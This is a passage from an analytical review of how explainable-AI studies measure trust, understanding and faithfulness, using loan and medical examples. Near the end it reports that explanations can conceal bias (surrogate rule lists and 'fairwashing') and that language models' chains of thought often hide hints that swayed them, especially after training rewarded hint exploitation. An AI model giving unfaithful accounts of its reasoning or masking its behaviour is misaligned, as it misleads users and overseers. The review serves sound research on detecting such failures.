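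In the final phase before release, two specialists rated how much they trusted the diagnoses and explanations, and the researchers combined these ratings with data on whether the model was correct. The average scores were between 0.06 and 0.20, where 1 would mean complete trust. Amengual-Alcover and colleagues concluded that "until trust is restored, this system is not suitable for real-world deployment".

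Holding the system back was sensible, and a measure that includes the model's correctness is better than a trust rating alone. But the conclusion makes two people's trust a condition for release. Amengual-Alcover and colleagues note that users' trust is irrelevant if an explanation lacks fidelity, their term for faithfulness. They left fidelity out of the evaluation because they considered no existing measure reliable enough. By their own reasoning, high trust scores would not have been enough to justify release. Yet they describe the procedure as "ensuring that only trustworthy models proceed to real-world application".

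*Enhancing quality of antimicrobial prescribing through 'Ask Eolas' (language model)* (Waldock, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger evidence of usefulness. Ask Eolas answers questions about antibiotics from hospital guidelines and cites its sources. In a simulation with 45 healthcare professionals, all 15 who used it prescribed correctly, compared with nine of the 15 who used an existing guideline app and seven of the 15 who used the ordinary guidelines. The Ask Eolas group also reported the highest confidence, a median of 94 out of 100.

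Under the heading "Transparency and trustworthiness", Waldock and colleagues cite Ask Eolas's high usability ratings and the prescribers' increased confidence, and write that the findings "underscore the central role of explainability in fostering trust". However, Ask Eolas differed from the other tools in much more than its citations, so the comparison can't show what the explanations contributed. And because everyone who used it prescribed correctly, the results give little idea of what prescribers would do with bad advice.

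In the paper's abstract, Waldock and colleagues add that the findings "align with TRUST-AI framework principles". They proposed this framework in the same paper and derived its components from their observations in the study, so the findings were almost certain to align with it. They are more careful about practical use, stressing that this was only a simulation and that real-world studies should follow.

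In *Complying with the EU AI Act* (2025), Seifi, Sukianto and colleagues claim that their work on XentricAI, a radar system that recognises hand gestures, provides "both technical advancements and regulatory compliance". They describe the expert group's seven requirements. When they explain how XAI supports transparency, they cite an earlier study in which explanations increased users' trust in virtual agents, which are a different kind of system from XentricAI. Their main results for XentricAI are technical. For example, it correctly described what was unusual about 97.5% of the gestures it flagged.

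Seifi and colleagues also acknowledge that the AI Act's obligations are "still too abstract to be directly mapped onto technical requirements", so it is hard to see how they could have established compliance. They say the Act only recommends a voluntary code of conduct for gesture recognition of this kind.

The wording of a measure can make users' trust look like evidence that a system is trustworthy. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists questionnaire items from earlier studies, including "This system is trustworthy", about a tool for diagnosing brain tumours. Agreement is a user's opinion, but a high score for "trustworthiness" could easily be mistaken for a measurement of the tool. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of evaluation methods, has a category called ethics that includes whether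 users find an explanation trustworthy. A developer using this classification could report users' opinions as a result about ethics.

### When understanding is part of the requirement

How much a comprehension test can show also depends on the requirement. Some requirements, such as the demand for intelligible information, are partly requirements that people understand something. If loan officers can't follow an explanation, the lender hasn't given them intelligible information, however accurate its model is. A well-designed comprehension test is direct evidence of whether such a requirement is met, and a bad result may be decisive.

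Understanding is meant only to help meet other requirements, such as safe use and deserved trust. It may help a loan officer notice a system's mistake, but an officer can also understand an explanation and still miss the mistake, or catch it without understanding the explanation, by checking the applicant's file. Article 13 of the AI Act requires that people be able both to interpret a system's output and to use it appropriately. A comprehension test could provide evidence that they can interpret the output, but it would not test whether they can use it appropriately.

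It is easy to confuse participants' understanding of an explanation with evidence that an ethical requirement is met. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) states that XAI methods describe the outputs of opaque models, "thereby satisfying the needs of the end-users". A clinician also needs to know when an output is wrong, which a description may not reveal. The paper states, however, that XAI alone can't fulfil every obligation under the AI Act.

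People disagree about whether explainability matters in itself or only as a means to something else. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate in medicine, quotes the view that it is "an instrumental means of establishing and maintaining trust and control", with no critical value of its own. The review also includes the argument that clinicians don't need an in-depth explanation of each output if they are satisfied that the technology is accurate and reliable. On these views, a system could be safe and deserve trust even if few people understood it, so a poor comprehension score would not show that it was unsafe or untrustworthy. Someone who thinks that a refused applicant is owed reasons would disagree, because the reasons would matter even if giving them made no decision more accurate.

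When understanding is only a means to a result, it is better to test the result. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, asked eight professionals to mark brief disruptions of sleep in patients' recordings, with help from either a black-box or a transparent version of an AI system. When the professionals used the AI to check their finished work, their median performance at identifying these disruptions was about 30% better with the transparent version than with the black-box version. The sample was small, and answers were judged by the same standard used to train the AI, which favours people who follow the AI. But the researchers measured both how well people did the job and how they felt about the system.

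### How much a good result should count

An invented example shows why a comprehension test can be sound and still say little about trustworthiness. Imagine 200 AI systems, of which 100 are trustworthy and 100 are not. Before any test, the chance that a randomly chosen system is trustworthy is 50%. Now suppose that 80 of the trustworthy systems and 75 of the untrustworthy ones would pass a comprehension test. In total 155 systems pass, and 80 of them are trustworthy:

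80 / (80 + 75) ≈ 52%

The pass raises the probability that the system is trustworthy by only about two percentage points. The strength of this evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the pass rate among trustworthy systems divided by the pass rate among untrustworthy ones. Here it is 80/75, or about 1.07. A ratio of 1 would mean that a pass made no difference.

The result changes if fewer untrustworthy systems pass:

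| Trustworthy systems that pass | Untrustworthy systems that pass | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being trustworthy after a pass | Chance after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 1.07 | 52% | 44% |
| 80% | 40% | 2 | 67% | 25% |
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% | 20% |

Trustworthy systems pass at the same rate in every row, so the test becomes more informative only because more untrustworthy systems fail it. The probability that a passing system is trustworthy also depends on how common trustworthy systems are. If only 10% of systems were trustworthy, a pass on the best of these tests would raise that probability to about 31%.

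Trustworthy and untrustworthy systems could well pass at similar rates in practice, because clear writing and a good layout make an explanation easier to understand whether or not the underlying model is good. Careful developers may produce somewhat better models and explanations, which would give the test a little value. But a developer with a poor model could keep revising its explanations until participants passed. If 90% of untrustworthy systems passed, a pass would lower the probability that a system is trustworthy to 47%.

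Recruiting more participants would give the lender a more precise estimate of how many people understood its explanations, but a bad system with clear explanations would still pass. To tell good systems from bad ones, the lender would have to add tasks that are harder to pass with a bad system. It could check the explanations against the model's behaviour, for example, or include cases where the model is wrong and see whether loan officers overrule it.

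## How studies measure understanding

To measure understanding, researchers may ask people how well they understand a system, check what they took from an explanation, have them predict the system's output, or ask them to describe how it works. People can do well on any of these tasks without understanding the system, but this is much harder on some tasks than on others, so the choice of task affects how easily a bad system could pass.

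Studies also differ in what participants are supposed to understand. According to *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), the report of a research meeting at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, Timo Speith reviewed 160 publications and found nearly 250 properties that researchers had proposed for evaluating explainable AI. He recommended distinguishing between understanding an explanation, understanding an output and understanding the model. For example, a rejected applicant may understand the sentence "your income was too low" without knowing how the model treats other applicants.

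### Self-ratings

The simplest method is to have participants rate their own understanding. One well-known questionnaire is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. The version in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) has eight statements, which participants rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The first is "Based on the explanations, I understand how the trained model works". Others are about whether the explanations are satisfactory, complete and detailed enough.

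Hoffman and colleagues defined explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users "feel that they understand" the system, and a high score is good evidence of that feeling. Two of the statements users rate are that the explanations show how accurate the model is and that they let the user judge when not to trust it. Agreement does not prove that either is true, because a loan officer could agree with both and still be wrong about the model's accuracy and trust it in the wrong cases.

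To validate the scale, Hoffman and colleagues had 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers judge whether each statement was needed. Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of familiar technology, such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged about 43 points and the bad ones 30, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. The scale may therefore detect visibly poor explanations, but this test could not show whether it detects a fluent but wrong one, such as the language model's paragraph about the venture applicant.

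Ratings of different qualities also tend to rise and fall together. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) uses participants' ratings of explanations in 30 scenarios for understandability, completeness, trust, fairness and other qualities. Scenarios that scored well on one quality often scored well on the rest. Some explanations may be better in every way. People may also form a general impression of an explanation and base every rating on it, in which case their rating of understanding partly reflects how much they liked the explanation.

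People may also prefer explanations that contain less information. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes an experiment by Lage and colleagues in which satisfaction fell as explanations became more complex, so developers may get higher ratings by leaving information out.

Participants may interpret the word "understand" differently from the researchers. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to connect a phone to it, not to learn about radio waves. Similarly, a loan officer might agree with the statement "I understand how the model works" because they know which scores lead to a refusal.

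### Comprehension questions

Comprehension questions have right and wrong answers. In an example from *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing* (Small, Xuan and colleagues, 2023), a participant reads that a system rejected a loan request because of the applicant's income of €42,000. The participant then judges the statement "Income was the strongest factor in this specific loan application" as "true", "false", "can't say" or "don't know".

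Questions that repeat the content of an explanation mostly test reading. A correct answer is evidence that the participant took in the explanation, but when the answer is "income", a participant can get it right by remembering the word, without knowing whether a higher income would have helped.

Small and colleagues also include questions about what an explanation leaves out. Their next statement is "Increasing the monthly loan repayment to €400 will change the automated decision". The explanation mentions only income, so the best answer is "can't say". A participant who answers "true" has assumed something that isn't in the explanation.

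These questions belong to their 3-C framework, which measures three things separately:

- **Comprehension** is the gap between the information an explanation offers and what the person understands. It includes knowing what the explanation does not cover.
- **Confidence** is how certain people are of their own understanding. After a comprehension question, participants rate how sure they are of their answer.
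- **Contentment** is how reliable and informative people find the explanation. A sample statement is "The explanation was easy to interpret".

With separate scores, researchers can identify participants who are confident, content and wrong. A satisfaction questionnaire would count these people as successes.

Small and colleagues proposed the framework without testing it, but a later experiment suggests that the distinction matters. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants found explanations easier to understand when they understood the stated content well and the unstated content poorly. For instance, they rated charts of feature importance as easier than counterfactuals. An explanation can therefore seem clear partly because people don't notice its limits. *Explanation Navigator* reviews related evidence that non-experts may treat an explanation of one decision as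 a general rule. Questions about the stated content alone would not reveal these mistakes.

### Predicting the output

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested understanding with forward simulation. They showed people a loan application and asked what risk of default the model would predict. There were five possible answers, from 0–20% to 81–100%.

If the application is new to the participants, they can't copy the answer from an explanation. Good predictions are therefore stronger evidence of understanding than good answers about the explanation's text. But participants can also predict well without understanding the model. If a model refuses 80% of applicants, a participant who always answers "refuse" will be right 80% of the time. Common sense also helps, because most people and most models would rate a person with unpaid debts as risky.

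Researchers can address the first problem with a balanced set of cases. Chromik and colleagues used two applications at the extremes, two with fairly low predicted risks, and two with fairly high ones. The second problem requires a control group that makes the same predictions without explanations. Röber and colleagues included one in their house-price study and found that no type of explanation improved people's guesses. Researchers can also include cases in which the model is wrong. Someone who relies on common sense will tend to give the correct answer in these cases, and so fail to predict the model's answer.

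A poor score is harder to interpret. Chromik and colleagues' model combined the votes of 100 decision trees, which nobody could work through in their head, so a participant might know which factors mattered most and still choose the wrong range.

Counterfactual prediction tests whether people know how changing a particular factor would affect the system's output. For example, researchers might ask a refused applicant, "Would the system have approved the loan if the amount had been half as large?" Knowing this helps an applicant decide what to change before reapplying.

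If the two possible answers are balanced, guessing is right about half the time. People can also answer this question using common sense, since smaller loans usually look safer. A question about the purpose of the loan might test understanding better, because in Pratama and Tseng's worked case the venture purpose slightly lowered the estimated risk, and many people would probably expect the opposite.

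An explanation may also contain the answer to the question used to test understanding. Small and colleagues give the example "Had your income been €10,000 more, you would have been awarded the loan". Asking people whether €10,000 more would have changed the decision would only test whether they had read the explanation.

### Describing the rule in words

Researchers can also ask participants to describe how the system works, with a prompt such as "Explain how the AI decides which loans are risky". Chromik and colleagues asked for 50 to 100 words on how their model made predictions in general.

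A specific, correct description is hard to produce by luck. A description can also reveal mistakes that researchers did not think to include in a multiple-choice test, such as believing that the model uses information it never receives.

A participant asked to describe how a credit model works could write "it looks mainly at income and credit history" without having learned anything from the explanation, because that is roughly true of many credit models. Others might repeat phrases they had just read. Researchers can reduce both problems by deciding beforehand which model-specific details an answer must contain, and by asking about cases the explanations didn't cover. Some people also understand more than they can put into words, so written answers may underestimate their understanding.

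Researchers can't always tell who wrote an answer in an online study. Chromik and colleagues excluded one participant whose text most likely came from a bot, and language models have since become much better at writing such descriptions.

### Placebic explanations

A placebic explanation looks like a reason but adds no information. The term comes from a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people would accept uninformative excuses for small inconveniences. Placebic explanations are useful for testing a measure of understanding, because they should score lower on it than real explanations.

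Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested explanations using chess puzzles. Participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk worked through up to ten practice puzzles and five test puzzles about two common tactics, forks and pins. When they made a mistake in practice, a computer assistant recommended a move. One group received only the recommendation. Another also received placebic explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which added no information to the recommendation. The third group received what the researchers called actionable explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves.

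Nobody received help in the test. The score for each puzzle rewarded both accuracy and speed:

score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

For example, someone who solved a puzzle in two moves and 50 seconds scored 0.1. The actionable group averaged 0.129 in the test and the placebic group 0.102, and the difference was statistically significant. The group without explanations averaged 0.110, which did not differ significantly from the actionable group's average.

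Satisfaction with the practice section and with the assistant did not differ significantly between the three groups, so even the real explanations did not clearly raise it. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that most explanations increase satisfaction, whatever their quality. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have annoyed people, because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. The study does show that the test, unlike the survey, distinguished the informative explanations from the empty ones.

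The study found no difference in satisfaction, but with only about 30 people answering the survey in each group, it could have missed one. Another reason for caution is that the researchers excluded unfinished, very slow and error-filled attempts, which left 208 of the 371 attempts at test puzzles.

The same team dealt with some of these problems in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025). This time 189 people, in three groups of 63, chose the age at which someone should start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. The best age depends on factors such as life expectancy, because people who claim later receive larger monthly payments but for fewer years. After each practice scenario, every participant saw the correct answer. The placebic group also read messages such as "claiming at 70 would produce the most benefits for this person". The actionable explanation for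 the same scenario was that the person would live a long time and so should claim later to increase the monthly payments.

| Average error per choice, in years | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic explanations | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable explanations | 2.95 | 2.52 |

The actionable group made significantly smaller test errors than the placebic group, but not significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations. It earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than both other groups.

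The two groups that received explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI agent. Shymanski and colleagues used a statistical test designed to show similarity, which indicated that any difference was smaller than half a point on a seven-point scale. This is better evidence of similarity than the chess study's lack of a significant difference. But again, placebic explanations did not make people more satisfied with the practice section than no explanation did. The two studies therefore show that people can be about equally satisfied whether they receive good explanations or empty ones, but not that any explanation will raise satisfaction.

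Ratings were somewhat informative. People who made larger errors in the test were less satisfied with the practice section (a correlation of −0.39) and thought the explanations had helped less (−0.32). Shymanski and colleagues take this as a sign that ratings depend on people's own performance instead of the quality of the explanations. The correlations are partly a result of the questions. One statement was "The practice section prepared me well for the test section", and people who had just done badly had good reason to disagree. Satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to performance (−0.07).

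Other research on placebic explanations gives mixed results. As Shymanski and colleagues recount, Eiband and colleagues found in 2019 that placebic explanations increased perceived trust in a nutrition app about as much as real ones. That year, Nourani and colleagues found that confidence differed between people who saw meaningful heatmaps and those who saw meaningless ones. People may notice a heatmap that highlights the wrong part of a picture more easily than an uninformative sentence.

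Both experiments by Shymanski and colleagues were also about learning a task. Participants who learned to spot a fork learned some chess, but they did not necessarily learn how the program chose its moves. The results apply most directly to systems that teach people.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Self-ratings can also be too high because people honestly overestimate what they know. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants learned a seven-point scale through examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. For four of these things, they wrote a step-by-step account of how it worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

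People rated their understanding of the mechanisms lower after trying to explain them. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. One likely reason is that people can easily tell whether they know a capital city, but can less easily tell what a complete explanation of a zip would include.

Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in explainable AI. Their participants acted as private lenders and explored a table of 16 loan applications, each with a predicted risk of default. Colours showed how much each detail of an application had raised or lowered the prediction, according to SHAP. They then described the model in writing, took an eight-question prediction test and saw their results. After each stage, they rated their understanding on a seven-point scale. The researchers ran the study with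 40 people supervised by video and with 107 online workers, who also saw the predictions without explanations at the start.

| Average perceived understanding after | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Describing the model in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

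The online group's average perceived understanding rose by 0.42 points after participants explored the explanations, but by the end of the study it was lower than before they saw them. Of the online participants, 72% ended with a lower rating than the one they gave just after exploring the explanations. If the study had stopped after the second stage, it would have reported that explanations improved perceived understanding.

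The test results show why. Six of the questions had five possible answers and two had three, so someone guessing at random would get, on average:

6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3 ≈ 1.9 out of 8

The online group averaged 2.7 and the supervised group 2.9. Participants had learned something, or had sensible expectations about lending, but most of their answers were wrong. They did not seem to notice this during the test, because their ratings fell significantly only after they saw their results.

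Writing a description lowered ratings significantly in the supervised group but not in the online group. Supervised participants spent nearly 11 minutes writing, while online workers spent less than seven. Many user studies recruit online workers, so adding a short writing task may not be enough to correct their overconfidence.

Everyone in the study saw the explanations before taking the test, so the results can't show how much the explanations helped. Some people's final ratings may also have been too low, since a disappointing result on a hard test can make people doubt what they do know. Meyers (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, reports that trying to explain an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. Ratings may therefore fall partly because people lose confidence in general, rather than because they discover a particular gap in their understanding.

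*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion of understanding could grow when people mistake a source's shallow explanation for a deep one, and it includes AI among the sources people consult.

### Explanations written by a language model

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote explanations of charts and heatmaps produced by established methods such as SHAP and LIME. Each text covered the AI system's purpose, how to read the chart, what it showed in that instance and what that meant in practice. These explanations raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26.

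The 128 participants saw seven scenarios twice, once with only the charts and some background, and once with the texts as well. Half the design reversed this order to balance practice effects. After each scenario, participants rated two statements, one for each outcome. The one for understanding was "I understand how the model works".

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* reports no test of participants' understanding. Participants did not predict an output or answer questions about the charts. They also did not have to judge whether the systems' predictions were correct, so the higher trust ratings could include more trust in wrong predictions.

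The researchers did not systematically measure the accuracy of the explanations either. While developing their instructions for the language model, they compared its explanations with ones written by experts and kept the version of the instructions that produced the closest match. This was sensible, but they report no error rate. They acknowledge that a chart may misrepresent the AI system and that the language model may then misread the chart.

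The increase in ratings is fairly reliable. It appeared in all seven scenarios and was about the same among the 75 participants who passed every attention check. But the study compared a text with no text. Without a placebic text of similar length, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from the information and how much from having something fluent to read. Participants also saw the same charts with and without help, so many could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find.

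Other results raise further doubts. Participants did not spend significantly longer on the pages with explanations, even though those pages had much more text. The explanations may have saved them time in interpreting the charts, or participants may have skimmed the explanations. In an earlier version of the study with 63 different participants, explanations from the older model GPT-4o raised perceived understanding by 0.43 points, slightly more than the newer model's did. The models can't be compared fairly because the samples were different, but there is no sign that a better model produced larger gains.

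The gains were largest among people who had used explainable AI tools least. They had more to learn, but the researchers also mention overconfidence as a possible reason. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes research in which novices benefited less from explanations than experts did but were more prone to illusory satisfaction. If that happened here, the largest gains would come from the least reliable ratings.

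### The case for asking people

Perceived understanding still has value. An explanation that confuses people is hard to use, and loan officers who feel lost may stop reading it. A lender that sends a refused applicant an incomprehensible letter also treats them disrespectfully, even if every number in it is right. Researchers have to ask people whether they feel confused or dismissed, because someone may answer a prediction test correctly and still find the experience bewildering.

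But the argument from respect does not justify giving people a false sense of understanding. Applicants who wrongly believe they understand the reasons for a decision are less likely to ask further questions and may waste effort on changing the wrong thing.

Critics of current studies may still want to use ratings. At Dagstuhl, Simone Stumpf gave a talk called "Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?", which returned to the field's original aims of understanding and appropriate trust. Stumpf complained that many studies never involve people, that researchers define and measure technical qualities inconsistently, and that the field lacks consistent human-centred measures. Stumpf suggested that these measures could be both subjective and objective.

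The seminar's report recommends measuring perceived and demonstrated understanding together, so that researchers can see whether people judge their own understanding accurately. Overconfident users may use a system too much, and underconfident ones too little. Stumpf and colleagues also advise researchers to assess understanding before and after the explanation, and to look at scores on individual questions as well as the total. For example, a loan officer who scores 80% might have missed every question about self-employed applicants.

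Better controls would fix much of this problem. The lender could randomly give each loan officer real explanations, placebo explanations of the same length, or none. All three groups would predict the model's output for new applications, including some where that output defies common sense, and rate their confidence in each answer. If the officers with real explanations felt more confident than the others but predicted no better, the lender would know that the explanations had reassured them without teaching them anything useful about the model.

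*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) proposes that developers identify what an explanation leaves unspecified and add a second explanation to help prevent misunderstandings. For example, if a counterfactual explains a loan decision in terms of income, the second explanation might cover the size of the loan.

How much testing is worthwhile depends on what people need the explanation for. Shymanski and colleagues accept that a placebic explanation is sometimes enough. A patient may only want to know that the medicine a system recommends treats their condition, not how it works. The doctor deciding whether to prescribe it needs to know more, and a satisfaction questionnaire would be a poor test of the doctor's understanding.

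## Whether an understood explanation is true of the system

A person can fully understand an explanation and still be wrong about the system, because the explanation may be wrong. Anyone who believed the language model's paragraph about the venture applicant would have been misled in this way.

### How researchers test faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the system's output. Some papers call it correctness or fidelity. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to test it.

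One test is to remove or alter the features that the explanation ranks as most important and see how the output changes. If loan size strongly affected the venture applicant's score, replacing it with a typical amount should lower the estimated risk considerably, while replacing a feature near the bottom of the ranking should make little difference.

The test's result depends on how researchers remove a feature. A credit model still needs a figure for the size of the loan, so researchers have to substitute one, and using the average, zero or a random amount may lead to different conclusions about the same explanation. Some substitutes also create applications unlike any the model has seen, such as a request to borrow nothing, and its response to these may show little about how it treats ordinary ones.

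The other test compares the explanation with a known ground truth. Real data rarely include one, so researchers usually create artificial data in which they decide which features determine the right answer. They train a model on the data and check whether the explanation highlights those features.

But a model can be accurate without using the feature that determines the right answer. It may have learned a shortcut, such as a second feature that nearly always accompanies the intended one. An explanation that correctly identified the shortcut would then fail the test, while one that highlighted the intended feature would pass despite being false of the model.

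### An experiment with partly wrong explanations

Neither test involves people, so a good score doesn't show that anyone will learn more from the explanation. Baer and colleagues studied the link between correctness and learning by giving people explanations that varied in correctness.

The researchers recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree through Prolific, an online recruitment service. Participants looked at wavy lines and predicted whether an AI would put each one in Class A or Class B. The researchers had made each line from a random path of 200 points and added either a peak, for Class A, or a dip, for Class B, at a random place. The random path had peaks and dips of a similar size, so the added one was hard to find without help. A heatmap highlighted the part of the line to look at but didn't show the class, so participants still had to work out that a peak meant one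 class and a dip the other.

Participants were split into four groups. In one group, the highlighted area fully matched the correct part of the line. In the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the correct part. Everyone practised on 20 lines and saw the AI's answer after each prediction. They then predicted the AI's answers for 20 new lines without feedback, a test of forward simulation. Someone guessing would be right half the time, for a score of .50.

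| Correctness of explanations | Participants | Average score | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 |

Scores were significantly lower with the 70% and 55% explanations than with fully correct ones. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because the data fit both a drop of nearly .15 and no drop at all. Going from 70% to 55% made little difference, perhaps because most people were already close to guessing. Baer and colleagues suggest that explanations stop being useful for this task below some threshold between 70% and 100%.

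Even fully correct explanations helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, while many others stayed near chance. Only 14 participants, including 12 of the 23 high scorers, described the right pattern when asked what the AI used. The other 11 high scorers may have recognised the pattern without being able to put it into words.

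Self-ratings were a poor guide to what people had learned. Among participants with fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 37% of those whose explanations were 55% correct and whose predictions were barely better than chance. Ratings correlated with prediction accuracy only in the fully correct group, and only weakly to moderately (.28 to .43). In the other groups, the correlations were mostly close to zero. So developers who don't know how faithful their explanations are can't tell whether users' ratings reflect actual understanding.

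Some participants who named the wrong pattern may have understood their explanations well. If a heatmap partly covered an irrelevant slope, a careful reader could conclude that the AI used slopes.

The prediction test detected the worst explanations because participants had almost no other basis for their predictions. In lending, participants might have used common sense to predict just as accurately with the worst explanations as with better ones.

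The researchers simulated the AI's decisions and drew the heatmaps themselves instead of using a real model. This let them set exactly how correct each heatmap was, but real explanations can go wrong in more ways than being slightly out of place. The study also had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether partly wrong explanations were worse than none. And because the simulated AI was always right, no explanation could reveal a fault in it.

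### Explanations that hide a fault

An unfaithful explanation can conceal a fault in a system. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed how this could happen with a model that predicted whether defendants would flee or commit another crime if released on bail.

Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should and should not use. The students most often objected to race and gender, and most often wanted the model to consider previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court. They then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the two facts the students most often wanted.

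They explained it with surrogate models, which are simple models that imitate a black box's outputs. Here the surrogates were short lists of if-then rules. Researchers often judge a surrogate by its fidelity, in the narrow sense of how often its output matches the original's:

fidelity = cases in which the surrogate and the model agree / all cases

Lakkaraju and Bastani made three surrogates with nearly equal fidelity but different features. They showed each of 41 students either the model's actual rules or one of the surrogates, chosen at random, and asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it.

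| What students saw | Fidelity | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and the facts students wanted | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with only the facts students wanted | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are imprecise, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is very large. The students' written reasons also showed that their answers depended mainly on whether they saw race and gender in the rules. They seem to have understood the rules and drawn a sensible conclusion from them, and they would probably have done well on a comprehension test.

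A surrogate can mislead even if its fidelity is perfect. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved this with two features that always have the same value, x₁ = x₂. Suppose people object to x₂ but not to x₁:

- The model outputs 1 whenever x₂ ≥ 0.
- The surrogate outputs 1 whenever x₁ ≥ 0.

The surrogate and the model agree in every case, although the surrogate leaves out the only feature the model uses. Real features rarely match this closely, but a postcode may reveal enough about an applicant's ethnicity for a similar substitution to work. High fidelity in this sense therefore does not establish faithfulness.

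Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, considered a company that does this deliberately. They defined fairwashing as giving the false impression that a model respects ethical values, and wrote a program, LaundryML, to show that it was feasible. The program searches for rule lists with a low value of

(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × length

where error is how often the rules disagree with the black box, and unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. The company can raise β to make the explanation look fairer, usually at some cost in fidelity, and raise λ to keep it short.

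In one test, the black box used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Its predictions had a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. LaundryML found a rule list that agreed with the black box in about 91% of cases but had a gap of about 6 points. For each of 2,634 women with an unfavourable prediction, it also found a separate explanation, with rules that gave her the same result but treated men and women equally among people similar to her.

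In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that the fairwashed explanations could also justify later decisions about people other than those for whom the company made them, and that the explanations carried over to other black-box models. This makes fairwashing hard to detect in practice.

An honest developer could get a similar result by asking participants which of several equally high-fidelity explanations they prefer and choosing that one, since people who object to the use of race and gender will tend to favour explanations that leave them out.

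Letting people ask their own questions may help. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six other students an interactive version in which they could request explanations for particular groups, such as defendants of different races. Only one would trust the model, but six people are too few to show how well this works in general. A lender could more simply compare refusal rates between groups, which would expose a large gap whatever the explanations contained.

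### Reasoning written by language models

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question. This text is especially easy to mistake for a faithful explanation because it seems to show how the model reached its answer.

Researchers often test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

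Chen and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they found that when a hint had influenced the answer, the chain of thought revealed this 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length and detail were not signs of faithfulness. When further training led models to exploit hints for reward, their chains of thought revealed this less than 2% of the time.

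Young repeated the hint test on 12 openly available models, some of them newer, with 498 questions. The hints changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently more faithful. It also depended on the hint:

| Hint | Acknowledged |
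|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

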